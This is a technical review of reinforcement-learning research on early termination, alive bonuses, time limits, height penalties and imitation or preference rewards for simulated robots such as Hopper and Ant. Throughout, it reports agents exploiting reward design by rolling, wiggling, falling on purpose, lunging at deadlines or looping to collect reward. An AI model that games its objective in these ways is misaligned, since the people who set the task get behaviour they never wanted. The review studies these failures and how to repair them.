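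Sun and colleagues class the ban on falling as a "loose" constraint, one that the best policy would obey even if nobody enforced it. If so, ending the episode at a fall speeds up learning without changing the best gait. They assume this for Hopper but do not test it. If rolling along the floor earns more reward than hopping, the constraint is "tight" in their terms, and removing it changes the best gait.

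Their success without an alive bonus is also hard to reconcile with the results of Reda and colleagues, whose TD3 agent failed to learn to walk without one. In the Bullet version of Walker2D, the robot also loses points for unnecessary collisions and for joints close to their limits. An agent early in training may therefore have received negative reward per step, which would favour an early fall, but neither paper tests this explanation.

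Ending episodes at every fall limits the training data, so the robot never practises getting up. Even in tasks without falls, Sun and colleagues found that early termination kept agents in a small part of the state space and slowed their learning. They addressed this by giving TD3 a memory of its last few steps, which helped it cope with unfamiliar states. Reda and colleagues show the effect of narrow experience by varying how episodes start. When test poses covered half the range of each joint, a Walker2D trained from nearly identical starting poses scored 199, while one trained from equally varied poses scored 1793.

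### What a height limit catches

Hopper's rule checks both height and lean, so it usually ends the episode early in a fall, while the torso is still well above the floor. But a Hopper that leans 0.21 radians loses the rest of its episode even if it could have recovered with its next hop. The rule also does not distinguish a hop from an upright shuffle, as long as the robot stays within the limits.

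Ant's rule ignores orientation, and the shape of the body makes it even more lenient. The standard model's torso is a ball with a radius of 0.25 metres, so its centre stays above the Farama Foundation's lower limit of 0.2 metres even when the robot lies on its back. The robot then keeps its alive bonus of 1 per step and, if it lies still, has a return of about 100, the same as an Ant that stands. In practice, an episode can end before the time limit only if the torso rises above one metre or the simulation has a numerical error.

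Other versions of Ant have stricter rules. In Safety-Gymnasium, a set of tasks for safe reinforcement learning research, the episode ends when Ant falls headfirst. *Efficient On-policy Visual-RL via Stochastic Decoupled Policy Gradient* (2026) sets the height limits at 0.27 and 1.3 metres and adds a small reward for being upright. With the standard ball-shaped torso, the lower limit would end the episode when the torso touches the floor.

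A height limit that suits one robot can be badly wrong for another. *PhySA* (2026), an experiment on smoother walking, took its alive bonus code from Gymnasium's Humanoid, which required a height of at least 1.1 metres. Its robot, a Unitree G1, stands 0.793 metres tall, so it never received the bonus and lost 10 points at every step instead. With γ = 0.99, this adds up to −1000 for a robot that stays upright for ever, so if a fall ends the episode, the robot does best to fall immediately. Scaling the threshold to the robot's height lowered it to 0.61 metres, and the robot then received the bonus 94.1 per cent of the time. The walking still did not become measurably smoother, so the faulty threshold was not the experiment's only problem.

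### Deadlines

Running out of time is not a fall, but an algorithm can mistake it for one. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2018), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two situations. Sometimes the deadline belongs to the task, as in a contest to get as far as possible in 300 steps. In other cases it only restarts the robot now and then to give it more varied experience. The two situations need different learning targets, where r is the reward for the step and V is the estimated value of the next state:

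| | Deadline is part of the task | Deadline only restarts the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary step | r + γV, where V depends on the time left | r + γV |
| Fall | r | r |
| Time runs out | r | r + γV |

Pardo and colleagues use a two-state game to illustrate why an agent needs to know how much time is left. In the first state, the agent can wait and earn nothing, or jump to the second state and earn 1 point. It cannot leave the second state, and it loses a point on every later step. The best plan is to wait and jump at the last moment, but an agent that doesn't know how much time is left does best by never jumping.

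They found the same behaviour in Hopper. They trained it in episodes of 300 steps with PPO, a widely used algorithm, and included the remaining time among its observations. The robot hopped along efficiently and then threw itself forward just before the deadline, which they call a "photo finish". A fall forfeits less reward as the deadline approaches, so a little extra distance eventually becomes worth more than staying upright. For a Hopper that moves at 3 metres per second with an alive bonus of 1, a fall with 300 steps left forfeits about 380 points. With 50 steps left it forfeits 158, with 5 steps left about 20, and after the last step nothing.

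Such a policy is useless for a robot that should keep going, so in that case the algorithm has to bootstrap at the time limit. The error from not doing so is easy to estimate. Suppose the same Hopper never falls and the algorithm cannot distinguish one upright step from another. One target in 300 is then just the reward of 4, and the others are 4 + 0.99V. The estimate settles where V = 4 + 0.99 × (299/300) × V, which gives about 301 instead of 400. The algorithm underestimates the value of staying upright by a quarter, and therefore also how much reward a fall would lose.

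The error may go unnoticed early in training, because untrained robots fall long before the time limit. On tasks such as Walker2d and Humanoid, Pardo and colleagues found that standard PPO, which ignores the distinction, initially kept pace with a version that was given the time, but then levelled off. They suggest that as the robots improved, they reached the time limit more often, which made their training targets more contradictory. Without discounting, the conflict was worse, and the standard Hopper learned to stay in place and collect its alive bonus.

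A Hopper trained in 200-step episodes, with bootstrapping at the time limit, learned to hop for at least a million steps, more than two hours of simulated time. Reda and colleagues later confirmed the benefit with TD3. The gains were largest for Ant and HalfCheetah, which reach the time limit more readily than the other robots.

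## Rolling Hoppers and wiggling Ants when termination is removed, 2017 to 2020

Early termination ends an episode when the robot falls, so it doesn't show what the robot would do on the floor. Between 2017 and 2020, several research groups let episodes continue after a fall. Some wanted robots that could get up again, and others wanted robots that could learn without being reset. They penalised Hopper and Ant when the torso was at the wrong height. One group said it did this because Hopper had rolled and Ant had wiggled without the termination signal.

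### Robots that can get up

Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control*, looked for the simplest policies that could solve Gym's movement tasks. A linear policy, in which each motor command is a weighted sum of the observations plus a constant, scored 3651 on Hopper, close to the 3668 scored by a published neural network.

They argued that the tasks were too narrow. Gym starts every episode from nearly the same upright pose and ends it when the robot falls, so the robot practises only in a narrow range of states around one movement. The resulting policies are "trajectory centric", meaning they work only near the states the robot visited in training. The two-legged Walker walked well from an upright start, but a small push made it fall, and it could not get up. The Swimmer, a chain of three links, could not turn back after its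 heading changed.

Rajeswaran and colleagues therefore changed several things at once. They removed every termination rule and widened the range of starting states, so that Walker began some episodes face down on the ground. They made robots heavier or their motors weaker, because a robot with enough power can solve most of the tasks easily. They also replaced the reward. The new one for Hopper and Walker was:

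v_x − 3|p_z − p_des|² − 0.1|a|²

Here v_x is the forward speed, p_z the height of the torso, p_des the desired height and a the motor commands. The reward for Ant had the same form, with 0.01 in place of 0.1.

Under this reward, a Hopper lying one metre below the desired height loses 3 points per step, or 3000 points over 1000 steps. If it takes 100 steps to get up and then hops at 2 metres per second, it loses about 300 points on the floor and then gains up to 1800, so getting up earns a much higher total reward.

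The trained Hopper got up and then hopped normally, having learned both skills in the same training. Even a linear policy could make Walker stand up, though it walked less efficiently than policies with more parameters.

Rajeswaran and colleagues then compared three ways of training: with termination, without termination but from nearly identical starting states, and from varied starting states. They pushed Walker and Hopper for half a second along the direction of travel, which had not happened in training, and measured how far the robots got. Varied starting states were important for the best results, probably because a robot that always starts upright can practise getting up only after it falls, which rarely happens once it is good at walking or hopping.

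These experiments cannot show how the robots would have moved without the height term, since the new rewards for Hopper, Walker and Ant all contained it. Rajeswaran and colleagues also report that the changes to the robots' mass and motor strength made the motion look more realistic, so the reward does not fully explain the gaits.

### One life without resets

Lu, Mordatch and Abbeel (2019), in *Adaptive Online Planning for Continual Lifelong Learning*, studied a harsher setting in which the robot has a single life with no episodes or resets. The task can change during that life, and one early mistake can spoil everything that follows. Hopper had to match a target speed between 1 and 3 metres per second. In the hardest version, the target changed and the robot could not observe it. Ant had a target of 2 metres per second, and in one version a randomly chosen joint stopped working.

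Their method combines learning with planning. In each round, the planner uses a perfect model of the physics to simulate 40 sequences of motor commands, up to 80 steps ahead. It then blends them into one plan, giving far more weight to sequences with higher predicted returns. After at most eight rounds, the robot carries out the first action of the plan, and the process starts again.

The planner looks at most 80 steps ahead, which is 0.64 seconds of simulated time in Hopper. To account for what happens after a plan ends, it uses six neural networks that estimate the value of the plan's last state. It plans the full 80 steps when the six estimates disagree and can plan fewer when they agree. A policy learns from the planner's simulations and suggests plans to it. Lu, Mordatch and Abbeel name Hopper as a task where a high short-term gain brings a longer-term penalty, and a short-sighted planner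 does badly on such tasks.

They also trained TD3 by itself in the same setting and repeatedly tested its policy from the standard starting position. On Hopper with changing targets, TD3 learned much faster at first, but its policy then got worse, while the policy trained alongside the planner did not. When they trained both policies further on the first target speed, the planner's policy improved quickly, while TD3's was no better than a policy trained from scratch. They attribute the decline to poor exploration, which left TD3 without the right experience.

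### The remark about rolling and wiggling

The degenerate gaits appear in the paper's appendix on rewards. Lu, Mordatch and Abbeel write that it is harder for the agent to learn not to fall without termination. Hopper ended up "rolling" and Ant "wiggling". Both movements could reach the same speeds as the usual gaits, but the paper describes them as "not particularly meaningful or difficult to achieve". New rewards were meant to restore the "stable/interpretable behavior" of the standard task. "Interpretable" here refers to how the robot moves, not how its policy works.

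The appendix mentions these gaits only in a few sentences and reports no experiment on them. It does not say how many robots rolled or wiggled, which algorithm controlled them or what reward they had at the time. One example of each is enough to show that such gaits exist, but not how readily they arise.

The explanation is plausible, though. A reward that depends only on closeness to the target speed does not favour hopping over rolling, and rolling is probably easier to discover because it does not require balance.

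The new rewards add a penalty for height. With v for the speed, v* for the target speed and z for the height of the torso in metres, they are:

- Hopper: v* − |v − v*| − 5(z − 1.8)² − 0.1‖a‖²
- Ant: −|v − 2| − 3(z − 0.9)² − 0.01‖a‖²

The paper's table prints the penalties with plus signs, as though they were costs. Read literally as a reward, the Hopper formula would favour a robot that lies down and misses its target speed. The minus signs above fit the stated purpose and the version of the reward in a follow-up paper.

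The scores suggest that the repair worked for Hopper. In a test of the planner's settings on the version with hidden, changing targets, the average reward was between 0.42 and 0.47. At a target speed of 2 metres per second, a Hopper that matches the target with its torso at 1.3 metres earns 0.75 per step before the control cost. With its torso at 0.3 metres, it would earn 10 points less per step. If it had spent even 5 per cent of its time at that height, its average would have been about 0.25 at most. The robot must therefore have been upright nearly all the time, although an average reward cannot show whether it hopped.

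### Why a height penalty works

The follow-up paper came a year later. Lu, Abbeel and colleagues (2020), in *Reset-Free Lifelong Learning with Skill-Space Planning*, dropped the control cost and gave Hopper this reward:

−5(z − 1.8)² − |v − v*| + |v*|

The last term depends only on the target, so the robot cannot influence it. For a target speed of 2 metres per second, the reward per step works out as follows:

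| | Height term | Speed term | Constant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hop at 2 m/s, torso at 1.3 m | −1.25 | 0 | 2 | 0.75 |
| Stand still, torso at 1.3 m | −1.25 | −2 | 2 | −1.25 |
| Roll at 2 m/s, torso at 0.3 m | −11.25 | 0 | 2 | −9.25 |

Rolling at exactly the target speed scores 10 points per step less than hopping and 8 less than not moving. The roller cannot make up the difference by going faster, because speed above the target also lowers the score.

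Gymnasium's reward with termination switched off is much more lenient. A healthy Hopper moving at 2 metres per second earns 3 points per step, and one that rolls at the same speed earns 2, because it loses only the alive bonus. If the control costs are equal, a roll at more than 3 metres per second earns more than a hop at 2. In code that also gives the bonus to fallen robots, any roll faster than the hop earns more.

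The height penalty works because it changes which gait is best. Potential-based shaping could not do this, because its rewards add up to the same total for every gait. With γ = 0.99 and no time limit, the height penalty totals 125 points for a Hopper that stays at 1.3 metres and 1125 points for one that rolls at 0.3 metres.

The target of 1.8 metres is well above the height of a well-trained Hopper, which Lu and colleagues give as about 1.3 metres. Setting the target out of reach makes the penalty steeper at normal heights. Sinking from 1.3 to 1.2 metres adds 0.55 points to the penalty per step, compared with 0.05 if the target were 1.3 metres and the weight were the same. The drawback is that the robot also gains by stretching or jumping higher. A torso at 1.4 metres earns 0.45 points more per step than one at 1.3, enough to make up for missing the target speed by 0.45 metres per second.

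### Good policies that fell and stayed down

Lu and colleagues designed these rewards so that the best behaviour would resemble the best behaviour in Gym. They explain that the standard rewards contain little about stability because the termination rule provides that signal. They add that without the rule, even ordinary episodic training tends to fail if the episodes are much longer than the time a robot takes to fall.

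Lu and colleagues also showed that starting with a good gait does not solve the problem. They first trained Hopper in normal episodes until it performed almost perfectly, using algorithms including SAC, which learns from stored experience as TD3 does, and MBPO, which also learns a model of the physics. They then continued training without resets, and all the agents failed catastrophically. They attribute this to the continued updates to the policy and its value estimates. Each update changes the robot's behaviour a little, and without resets a single bad change can leave it on the floor permanently. They use the term "sink state" for a low-reward state that an agent struggles to escape.

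The agent mostly avoided failure when it planned just five steps ahead with a learned model and used SAC's value estimates for what came after, even though the updates continued.

The method they propose, LiSP, learns a collection of skills, which are short patterns of behaviour, and plans 180 steps ahead by choosing among skills instead of individual motor commands. It plans with a learned model, unlike the perfect model used in 2019. On Hopper, the target velocity changed every 1000 steps, from 0 to 1, −1, 2 and then −1 metres per second. Most LiSP runs remained stable and adapted at once, while SAC did poorly.

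The starting data, as well as the height penalty, favoured hopping in this experiment. LiSP began with a million steps of stored experience from a SAC agent that had learned to hop forward, and skills learned from such data are likely to resemble hopping whatever the reward.

Lu and colleagues score Hopper with a separate formula, in which 1 is perfect:

1 − 0.8 × (average height − 1.3)²/1.3² − 0.2 × |v − v*|/4

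The reward gives most of its weight to height. A Hopper that stands still at 1.3 metres scores 0.9 when the target is 2 metres per second, and one that rolls at the target speed with its torso at 0.3 metres scores 0.53. In a test in which LiSP learned only from stored data, it scored between 0.81 and 0.88 on three hopping tasks, against 0.27 to 0.49 for planners that chose individual motor commands. Those figures are good evidence that LiSP kept the robot off the floor, but much weaker evidence about its gait, since standing still could have scored as well.

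### The early-termination dilemma

Planning makes it possible to train without termination, but it can work badly when the rule is present. Wang, Bao and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared 11 algorithms that use a model of the physics with 4 that do not. They built Hopper and Ant in two variants, one that ends the episode at a failure and one that always runs for 1000 steps. Both variants have a height penalty:

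- Hopper: v − 0.1‖a‖² − 3(z − 1.3)² + 1
- Ant: v − 0.1‖a‖² − 3(z − 0.57)² + 1

The constant of 1 is an alive bonus the robot receives at every step. The table gives average scores over four runs. The algorithms that learn were trained for 200,000 steps. CEM is a planner that repeatedly samples action sequences and concentrates on the best ones. PETS-CEM uses CEM with a learned model, and SLBO uses a learned model to train a policy.

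| | Hopper, no termination | Hopper, early termination | Ant, no termination | Ant, early termination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | −2573 | 13 | 474 | 125 |
| CEM with a perfect model | 3232 | 257 | 12,115 | 226 |
| PETS-CEM | 1125 | 129 | 1166 | 82 |
| SLBO | −742 | 806 | 718 | 200 |
| TD3 | 2245 | 1057 | 956 | 260 |
| SAC | 726 | 1816 | 507 | 2013 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that early termination lowers the performance of model-based algorithms but seems almost necessary for efficient learning with complex bodies such as Humanoid. They call this the early-termination dilemma.

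The drop is most striking for the perfect-model planner, which in these runs planned as though the episode would never end. When Wang and colleagues included termination in its predictions, its score rose from 226 to 8074 on Ant but only from 257 to 261 on Hopper. A planning horizon of 100 steps raised the Hopper score to 818 and lowered the Ant score to 4340. They recommend a horizon of 30 steps for this planner, which is about a quarter of a second for Hopper. By the time a fall is that close, it may be too late to prevent it.

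Termination was even harder to handle with a learned model. Four methods were tested with PETS-CEM, including one that counted zero reward after the predicted end of an episode and another that let the robot continue for 100 extra steps so that the model could learn what happens around the boundary. The best scores were 802 for Hopper and 171 for Ant, still below the scores without termination. Larger penalties for ending the episode did not help much either. Ant scored around 8000 with a perfect model and a penalty five or more times the original, but never much more than 200 with a learned model.

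The general claim is weaker than these examples suggest. SLBO and several other model-based algorithms scored higher on Hopper with early termination. But a rise from a negative score is hard to interpret, because a Hopper that falls keeps losing points until step 1000 unless early termination stops the losses. Random actions score better with early termination for this reason alone. A drop is more informative, because a robot that never fails would earn the same in both variants.

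The two model-free algorithms in the table also differ. With early termination, SAC did much better on both robots and TD3 did much worse. These results do not fit a single rule about which kind of algorithm needs early termination.

An Ant that lies still with its torso 0.25 metres above the ground receives the constant reward of 1 per step and loses only 0.31 for its height, so it collects about 690 points over an episode without termination. SAC's 507 is lower and SLBO's 718 is barely higher, so neither score shows that the robot had learned to walk.

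The variants without termination soon became test tasks themselves. In *Bidirectional Model-based Policy Optimization*, Lai, Shen and colleagues (2020) used them for Hopper and Walker. Their algorithm learns one model that predicts what follows a state and another that predicts what came before it. Its lead over earlier methods was larger without termination. They suggest that robots encounter a wider range of states without it, which makes it more useful to start the simulations from promising ones. They compared learning speed and returns but did not address which gaits earned those returns.

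### What a height target leaves open

A height target specifies only one number about a body with many moving parts, so very different gaits can earn the same score. In the study by Wang and colleagues, the perfect-model planner scored 3232 points on Hopper, an average of 3.2 per step. An upright Hopper could earn that by moving at about 2.2 metres per second, but so could one rolling at about 5.2 metres per second with its torso at 0.3 metres.

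The same planner scored only 257 when episodes could terminate early and it was given no information about this. If this variant kept Gym's limits, Hopper must have sunk below 0.7 metres or leaned more than 0.2 radians early in the episode. A robot can lean much further than that while its torso stays close to the target height. The reward does not penalise posture, so only the termination rule restricted it.

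Ant's 12,115 points correspond to an average speed of at least 11 metres per second. In practice, an Ant can leave Gym's healthy range only by rising above one metre, so the planner's fast gait probably included high leaps. A torso at 1.1 metres loses only 0.84 points per step for its height, far less than the 11 points gained for speed. When the planner took termination into account, the score fell by a third. For this planner at least, termination was a tight constraint in the sense of Sun and colleagues, because it changed the best gait the planner could find, not just the speed of learning.

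None of the height penalties depends on the feet either. An Ant could hold its torso at the target height and wiggle forward without lifting a leg, and it would earn as much as an Ant that walked at the same speed with the same effort. Lu, Mordatch and Abbeel do not report how high their wiggling Ants held their bodies. The penalty gave the robots a reason to stop wiggling if they did it while lying on the floor, but if they were standing, the change in their behaviour would need another explanation.

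The designer also has to choose a weight, and published weights vary widely. The table compares an upright torso (1.3 metres for Hopper and 0.75 for Ant) with one near the floor (0.3 metres for Hopper and 0.25 for Ant).

| | Height penalty | Upright | Near the floor | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, Lu, Mordatch and Abbeel, and Lu and colleagues | 5(z − 1.8)² | 1.25 | 11.25 | 10.00 |
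| Hopper, Wang and colleagues | 3(z − 1.3)² | 0.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Ant, Lu, Mordatch and Abbeel | 3(z − 0.9)² | 0.07 | 1.27 | 1.20 |
| Ant, Wang and colleagues | 3(z − 0.57)² | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| Ant, Lu and colleagues | (z − 0.7)² | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

In all these rewards, each metre per second of speed earns one point per step, so the last column also gives the speed advantage, in metres per second, that would make up for being on the floor. When the reward has a target speed, an agent can gain that advantage only by moving at a speed closer to the target. Hopper in the 2020 paper cannot gain that much by rolling, but Ant needs only a small advantage. With a target of 1 metre per second, an Ant that wiggles on its belly at exactly that speed earns 0.80 points per step, while one that walks upright at 0.75 metres per second earns 0.75.

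## Episode length as hidden information in learning from people and demonstrations

A person watching a video can usually tell a hop from a shuffle, a distinction that a height penalty does not capture. Researchers have therefore also trained robots on human judgements or recorded examples instead of hand-written rewards. But if episodes still end when the robot falls, it is hard to know how much the robot has learned from people, because the ending gives it information about falling that no person supplied.

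### Learning a reward from comparisons

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots without giving them the reward for the task. Their method adds a second neural network, the reward model, which predicts a reward for each step. Three processes run side by side:

- The agent acts and learns from the predicted rewards.
- A person watches pairs of clips of the agent, each one to two seconds long, and picks the better clip.
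- The reward model adjusts its predictions to fit the person's choices.

If R_A and R_B are the sums of the predicted rewards over clips A and B, the model's probability that the person prefers A is:

exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))

A clip that leads by one point should win 73 per cent of the time, and a clip that leads by three points should win 95 per cent of the time. To allow for mistakes, Christiano and colleagues also assume that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time.

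On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 human comparisons nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. Hopper also learned a movement that had no reward function, repeatedly doing a backflip and landing upright, from 900 comparisons that took the researchers less than an hour.

Christiano and colleagues noticed that Gym's termination rules would have undermined the experiment, because an agent that cannot see the reward can still learn that falling ends the episode. They therefore gave all episodes the same length and replaced the termination rules with a penalty for leaving the permitted range. The agent had to learn this penalty from the comparisons, so with human raters, it could learn to avoid falls only if the raters judged them worse.

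Fixed episode lengths also solve a problem with the reward model. Comparisons between equally long clips cannot determine the zero point of the reward, because adding a constant to every step raises R_A and R_B equally and leaves the probability unchanged. Christiano and colleagues shift the learned rewards so that their average is zero, which does no harm if all episodes are equally long. But if a fall ends the episode, the constant acts as an alive bonus or penalty, and if it is low enough, diving earns more reward than hopping. A reward model could therefore predict every human choice correctly and still train the robot to dive.

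The raters judged gaits partly by written instructions, which specified some of the desired behaviour in place of the reward function. For Hopper, the instructions gave first priority to moving to the right and used height only to break ties, so a rater who followed them would prefer a fast roll to a slower hop. For Ant, the first priority was standing upright, followed by speed. Human feedback on Ant worked significantly better than feedback from a program that compared the clips' true rewards, and Christiano and colleagues attribute this to the instruction about standing upright.

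The timing of the comparisons matters too. When Christiano and colleagues collected them only at the start of training, the reward model captured just part of the task. In Pong, some agents then learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long rallies. A Hopper might similarly discover rolling only after the raters had finished, when they could no longer reject it.

### Movements that depend on history

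Some movements are easy to recognise but cannot be rewarded by scoring each moment separately. In *Preference Transformer*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) trained Hopper to do two backflips in each jump. The robot's position and speed at landing do not show how many times it has turned since take-off, so the reward has to depend on earlier steps.

Their reward model is a transformer, the type of neural network used in large language models. It predicts the reward for each step from all the steps up to that point. It also gives each step a weight that depends on the whole clip, so that a brief but decisive event can count for more than the rest. The weighted sums replace R_A and R_B in the formula above. Hopper learned the double backflip from 300 comparisons, collected in three rounds of 100. Hopper failed to learn it with a reward model that used only the current state and action.

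History also matters for ordinary hopping. Kim and colleagues told their raters, who were the researchers themselves, to mark down a Hopper that landed unsteadily, even if it had travelled further. They then trained policies on a fixed set of recordings from a partly trained Hopper. On a scale where 100 is expert performance, policies trained with the transformer's rewards scored 84.5, against 11.6 for those trained with rewards based only on the current step. When a program that compared task rewards replaced the human raters, the scores were 94.2 and 62.8. Results for the current-step rewards varied widely between runs, but the larger gap with human raters fits the idea that people judge a movement as a whole.

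The program's choices often differed from people's. In one pair of clips, the program chose an Ant that was closer to its goal but had flipped over, while the human rater chose the other.

### How an imitation reward gets its sign

People can provide demonstrations instead of comparisons. In adversarial imitation learning, a neural network called the discriminator learns to distinguish the expert's time steps from the agent's. The agent gets a higher reward the more its time steps resemble the expert's. The best-known such method is Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning (GAIL).

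Let D be the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a step came from the expert. Two common rewards are −log(1 − D) and log D. Both increase with D, so both favour expert-like steps. But D and 1 − D lie between 0 and 1, so their logarithms are negative, which makes −log(1 − D) always positive and log D always negative.

The sign of the reward matters only when episodes can differ in length. Most implementations give the absorbing state a reward of zero, often implicitly. The reward −log(1 − D) is positive, so every additional step then increases the return, however badly the agent moves. The reward log D is negative, so every additional step reduces the return, and the agent can gain by ending the episode early.

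An untrained discriminator makes the effect easy to see. Suppose it outputs D = 0.5 for every step, so that it contains no information about the expert. With natural logarithms and γ = 0.99, the two rewards give these returns:

| | −log(1 − D) | log D |
|---|---|---|
| Reward per step | 0.69 | −0.69 |
| Stay up for ever | 69.3 | −69.3 |
| Fall in the first step | 0.69 | −0.69 |

The positive version is an alive bonus of 0.69. In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) trained Hopper with such a discriminator and no demonstrations. The agent scored around 1000 points, about a third of the expert's score and more than an agent trained to copy the expert's actions directly. An imitation method can therefore earn a substantial score without imitating anyone. The score does not show that the robot hopped, since a Hopper that stands still for 1000 steps also collects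 about 1000 points.

A positive reward can also make an agent put off finishing a task. Kostrikov and colleagues illustrate this with three states, the last of which is the goal. The expert moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. An agent goes back to state 1 once before finishing. A fully trained discriminator gives D = 0.5 for the move from state 1 to state 2, D = 2/3 for the move to the goal, and D = 0 for the move back, which the expert never makes. With natural logarithms, the rewards are 0.69, 1.10 and 0, and the returns are:

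- expert: 0.69 + 0.99 × 1.10 = 1.78
- agent with one detour: 0.69 + 0 + 0.99² × 0.69 + 0.99³ × 1.10 = 2.44

The agent receives more reward than the expert it is supposed to imitate. The agent that rode a bicycle in circles exploited a one-sided reward in the same way.

Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, calculate when endless looping pays. Their imaginary discriminator gives a reward R for each expert action and nothing for any other. One step from the goal, the agent can finish and receive R, or alternate for ever between a wrong action and an expert one. Looping is then worth:

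γR + γ³R + γ⁵R + … = γR/(1 − γ²)

This is at least R whenever γ is 0.618 or more. With γ = 0.99, looping is worth almost 50 times as much as finishing.

*Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (Wang, 2021) compares eight reward formulas and shows the opposite bias. The table gives results for three of them, all with GAIL and the learning algorithm PPO. A score near 1 means successful imitation. Reacher is a jointed arm that has to reach a target.

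| | Can the episode end early? | −log(1 − D) | log D | log D − log(1 − D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | yes | 1.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Walker2d | yes | 1.07 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Ant | yes | 1.10 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| HalfCheetah | no | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| Reacher | no | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

The three formulas perform almost equally well when episodes have a fixed length, but only the positive one works when episodes can end early. This is strong evidence that the negative reward fails because of early endings and not because it describes the expert badly. Even Ant, which seldom fails its health check, can escape negative rewards by leaping above the one-metre limit to end the episode.

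The formula in the last column can give positive or negative rewards, and Jena and colleagues call it neutral. Early in training, however, the discriminator easily recognises a clumsy agent. If D = 0.1, the reward is −2.2 per step, so the agent does best by falling quickly and may never become good enough to earn positive rewards. Wang found that the algorithm also matters, because the same formula worked well with TD3 and poorly with PPO on another two-legged walker.

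Wang concludes that the positive formula is good enough for typical control tasks and that the bias towards long episodes may be less widespread than people had thought. But reaching a goal does not end the episode for any of the five robots in the table, so tests on them could not reveal that bias. In Jena and colleagues' grid worlds, where agents had to reach a goal or open a door, the positive formula succeeded in at most 3 per cent of tests.

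### A learned reward for the absorbing state

Kostrikov and colleagues address both biases by dropping the assumption that the absorbing state has zero reward. They append a number to each state that is 1 in the absorbing state and 0 elsewhere. The discriminator can then compare how often the expert and the agent end up in the absorbing state, and it assigns that state a reward as it does for any other state. If this reward is r_a, entering the absorbing state adds γr_a/(1 − γ) to the return.

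A clumsy Hopper with the reward log D − log(1 − D) and D = 0.1 on every step has a return of about −220 if it never falls. Under the usual assumption that steps after a fall earn zero reward, falling on the first step raises its return to −2.2. But an expert that never falls never enters the absorbing state, so the discriminator learns to give that state a low D as well. If this D is also 0.1, each imagined step after the fall earns a reward of −2.2, and falling at once returns about −220 too. The agent can then improve its return only by moving more like the expert.

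The repair also works when the aim is to end the episode. In the three-state example, both the expert and the agent eventually reach the absorbing state. If the discriminator assigns that state D = 0.5, each step there gives a reward of 0.69. The expert's return rises to 69.7 and the detouring agent's to 69.0, so the direct route now has the higher return.

Kostrikov and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a block or push one block next to another. People had recorded 600 demonstrations with a virtual-reality headset. With −log(1 − D) and no special treatment of the absorbing state, the agent failed completely, but with the learned reward it quickly learned to imitate the demonstrations. The full method also needed about a tenth of the usual experience, because it reused old data, not because it corrected the bias.

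A single absorbing state becomes a problem when an episode can end in several ways. Jena and colleagues tested this in a grid world with four doors, where opening any door ended the episode but only the red one counted as success. Their version of the method by Kostrikov and colleagues succeeded in 26 per cent of tests, about as often as choosing a door at random, while the neutral reward succeeded in 97 per cent. But the neutral reward failed on Hopper and Ant in Wang's experiments, so neither remedy removes the bias in every task.

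*LS-IQ* (2023) reports that an imitation method without a discriminator can also be biased towards long or short episodes for the same reason, and it likewise learns the value of the absorbing state. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tasks, tests for this bias with two versions of a tiny world in which the agent can move back and forth until time runs out or end the episode early. Every reward is +1 in one version and −1 in the other, so an algorithm with a fixed bias towards long or short episodes does well on one and badly on the other.

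Some recent projects still choose the sign by hand. In *Toward Efficient and Robust Behavior Models for Multi-Agent Driving Simulation*, Konstantinidis, Sackmann and colleagues (2025) trained simulated drivers to imitate real traffic. An episode ended when a car crashed or left the road. The discriminator usually recognised the simulated drivers, so their average reward was negative and they tended to end their episodes as fast as possible. An earlier project had solved this by adding 5 to every reward. Konstantinidis and colleagues instead adjusted the constant throughout training to keep the average reward at a chosen level, because otherwise the cars would have had less reason to avoid crashes as the discriminator improved.

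When a crash ends the episode, a large enough fixed constant changes the optimal behaviour, because it makes a long, unrealistic drive worth more than a short, realistic one. They describe the constant as leaving the optimal behaviour unchanged with respect to the discriminator, which is not true in this case.

*Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards* (2026) describes the opposite correction for robots that handle objects. Success ends their episodes, so positive rewards encourage them to "stay alive" and never finish. Subtracting the largest possible reward fixes this by making every reward negative. In both cases, the designers had to know whether ending an episode was good or bad, and supplied this information separately from the demonstrations.

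### The case for fixed-length episodes

The maintainers of imitation, a software library for learning from demonstrations and preferences, object that the fix by Kostrikov and colleagues corrects the bias but not the information leak. The termination rule was designed for the task, so it contains a good deal of information about the reward. Learning a reward for the absorbing state lets all algorithms exploit this information equally well, but a test that includes the information still does not measure how much they learned from people.

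In CartPole, for example, any positive constant reward makes an agent balance the pole for as long as possible, so it only has to learn what the maintainers call "a single bit: the sign of the reward". Success in CartPole is therefore weak evidence of how the algorithm would perform on a real task whose ending is less informative.

They recommend testing such methods only in episodes of fixed length. By default, their library stops with an error if a user tries to train GAIL or a preference-based method on episodes of varying length. The check does not apply to methods that copy individual actions, because these do not use episode length. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the same advice for comparing existing algorithms, and adds that some neural networks can produce rewards of only one sign, whatever the demonstrations. *Learning from Preferences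 and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) also uses fixed-length episodes, in a version of the game Lunar Lander that always lasts 250 steps.

Fixing episode length has a drawback because, as the maintainers acknowledge, early termination speeds up training. Without it, the demonstrations or raters must also teach a Hopper not to roll. A test of learning from people is meant to include that extra work, but someone who just wants a working robot has less reason to give up a useful termination rule.

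The maintainers therefore allow exceptions. If the termination rule is trivial and the task is hard, such as solving a Rubik's cube with a robot that must not fall over, the rule reveals little about the solution. Researchers may then keep the rule, but they should say so prominently.

### When a person ends the episode

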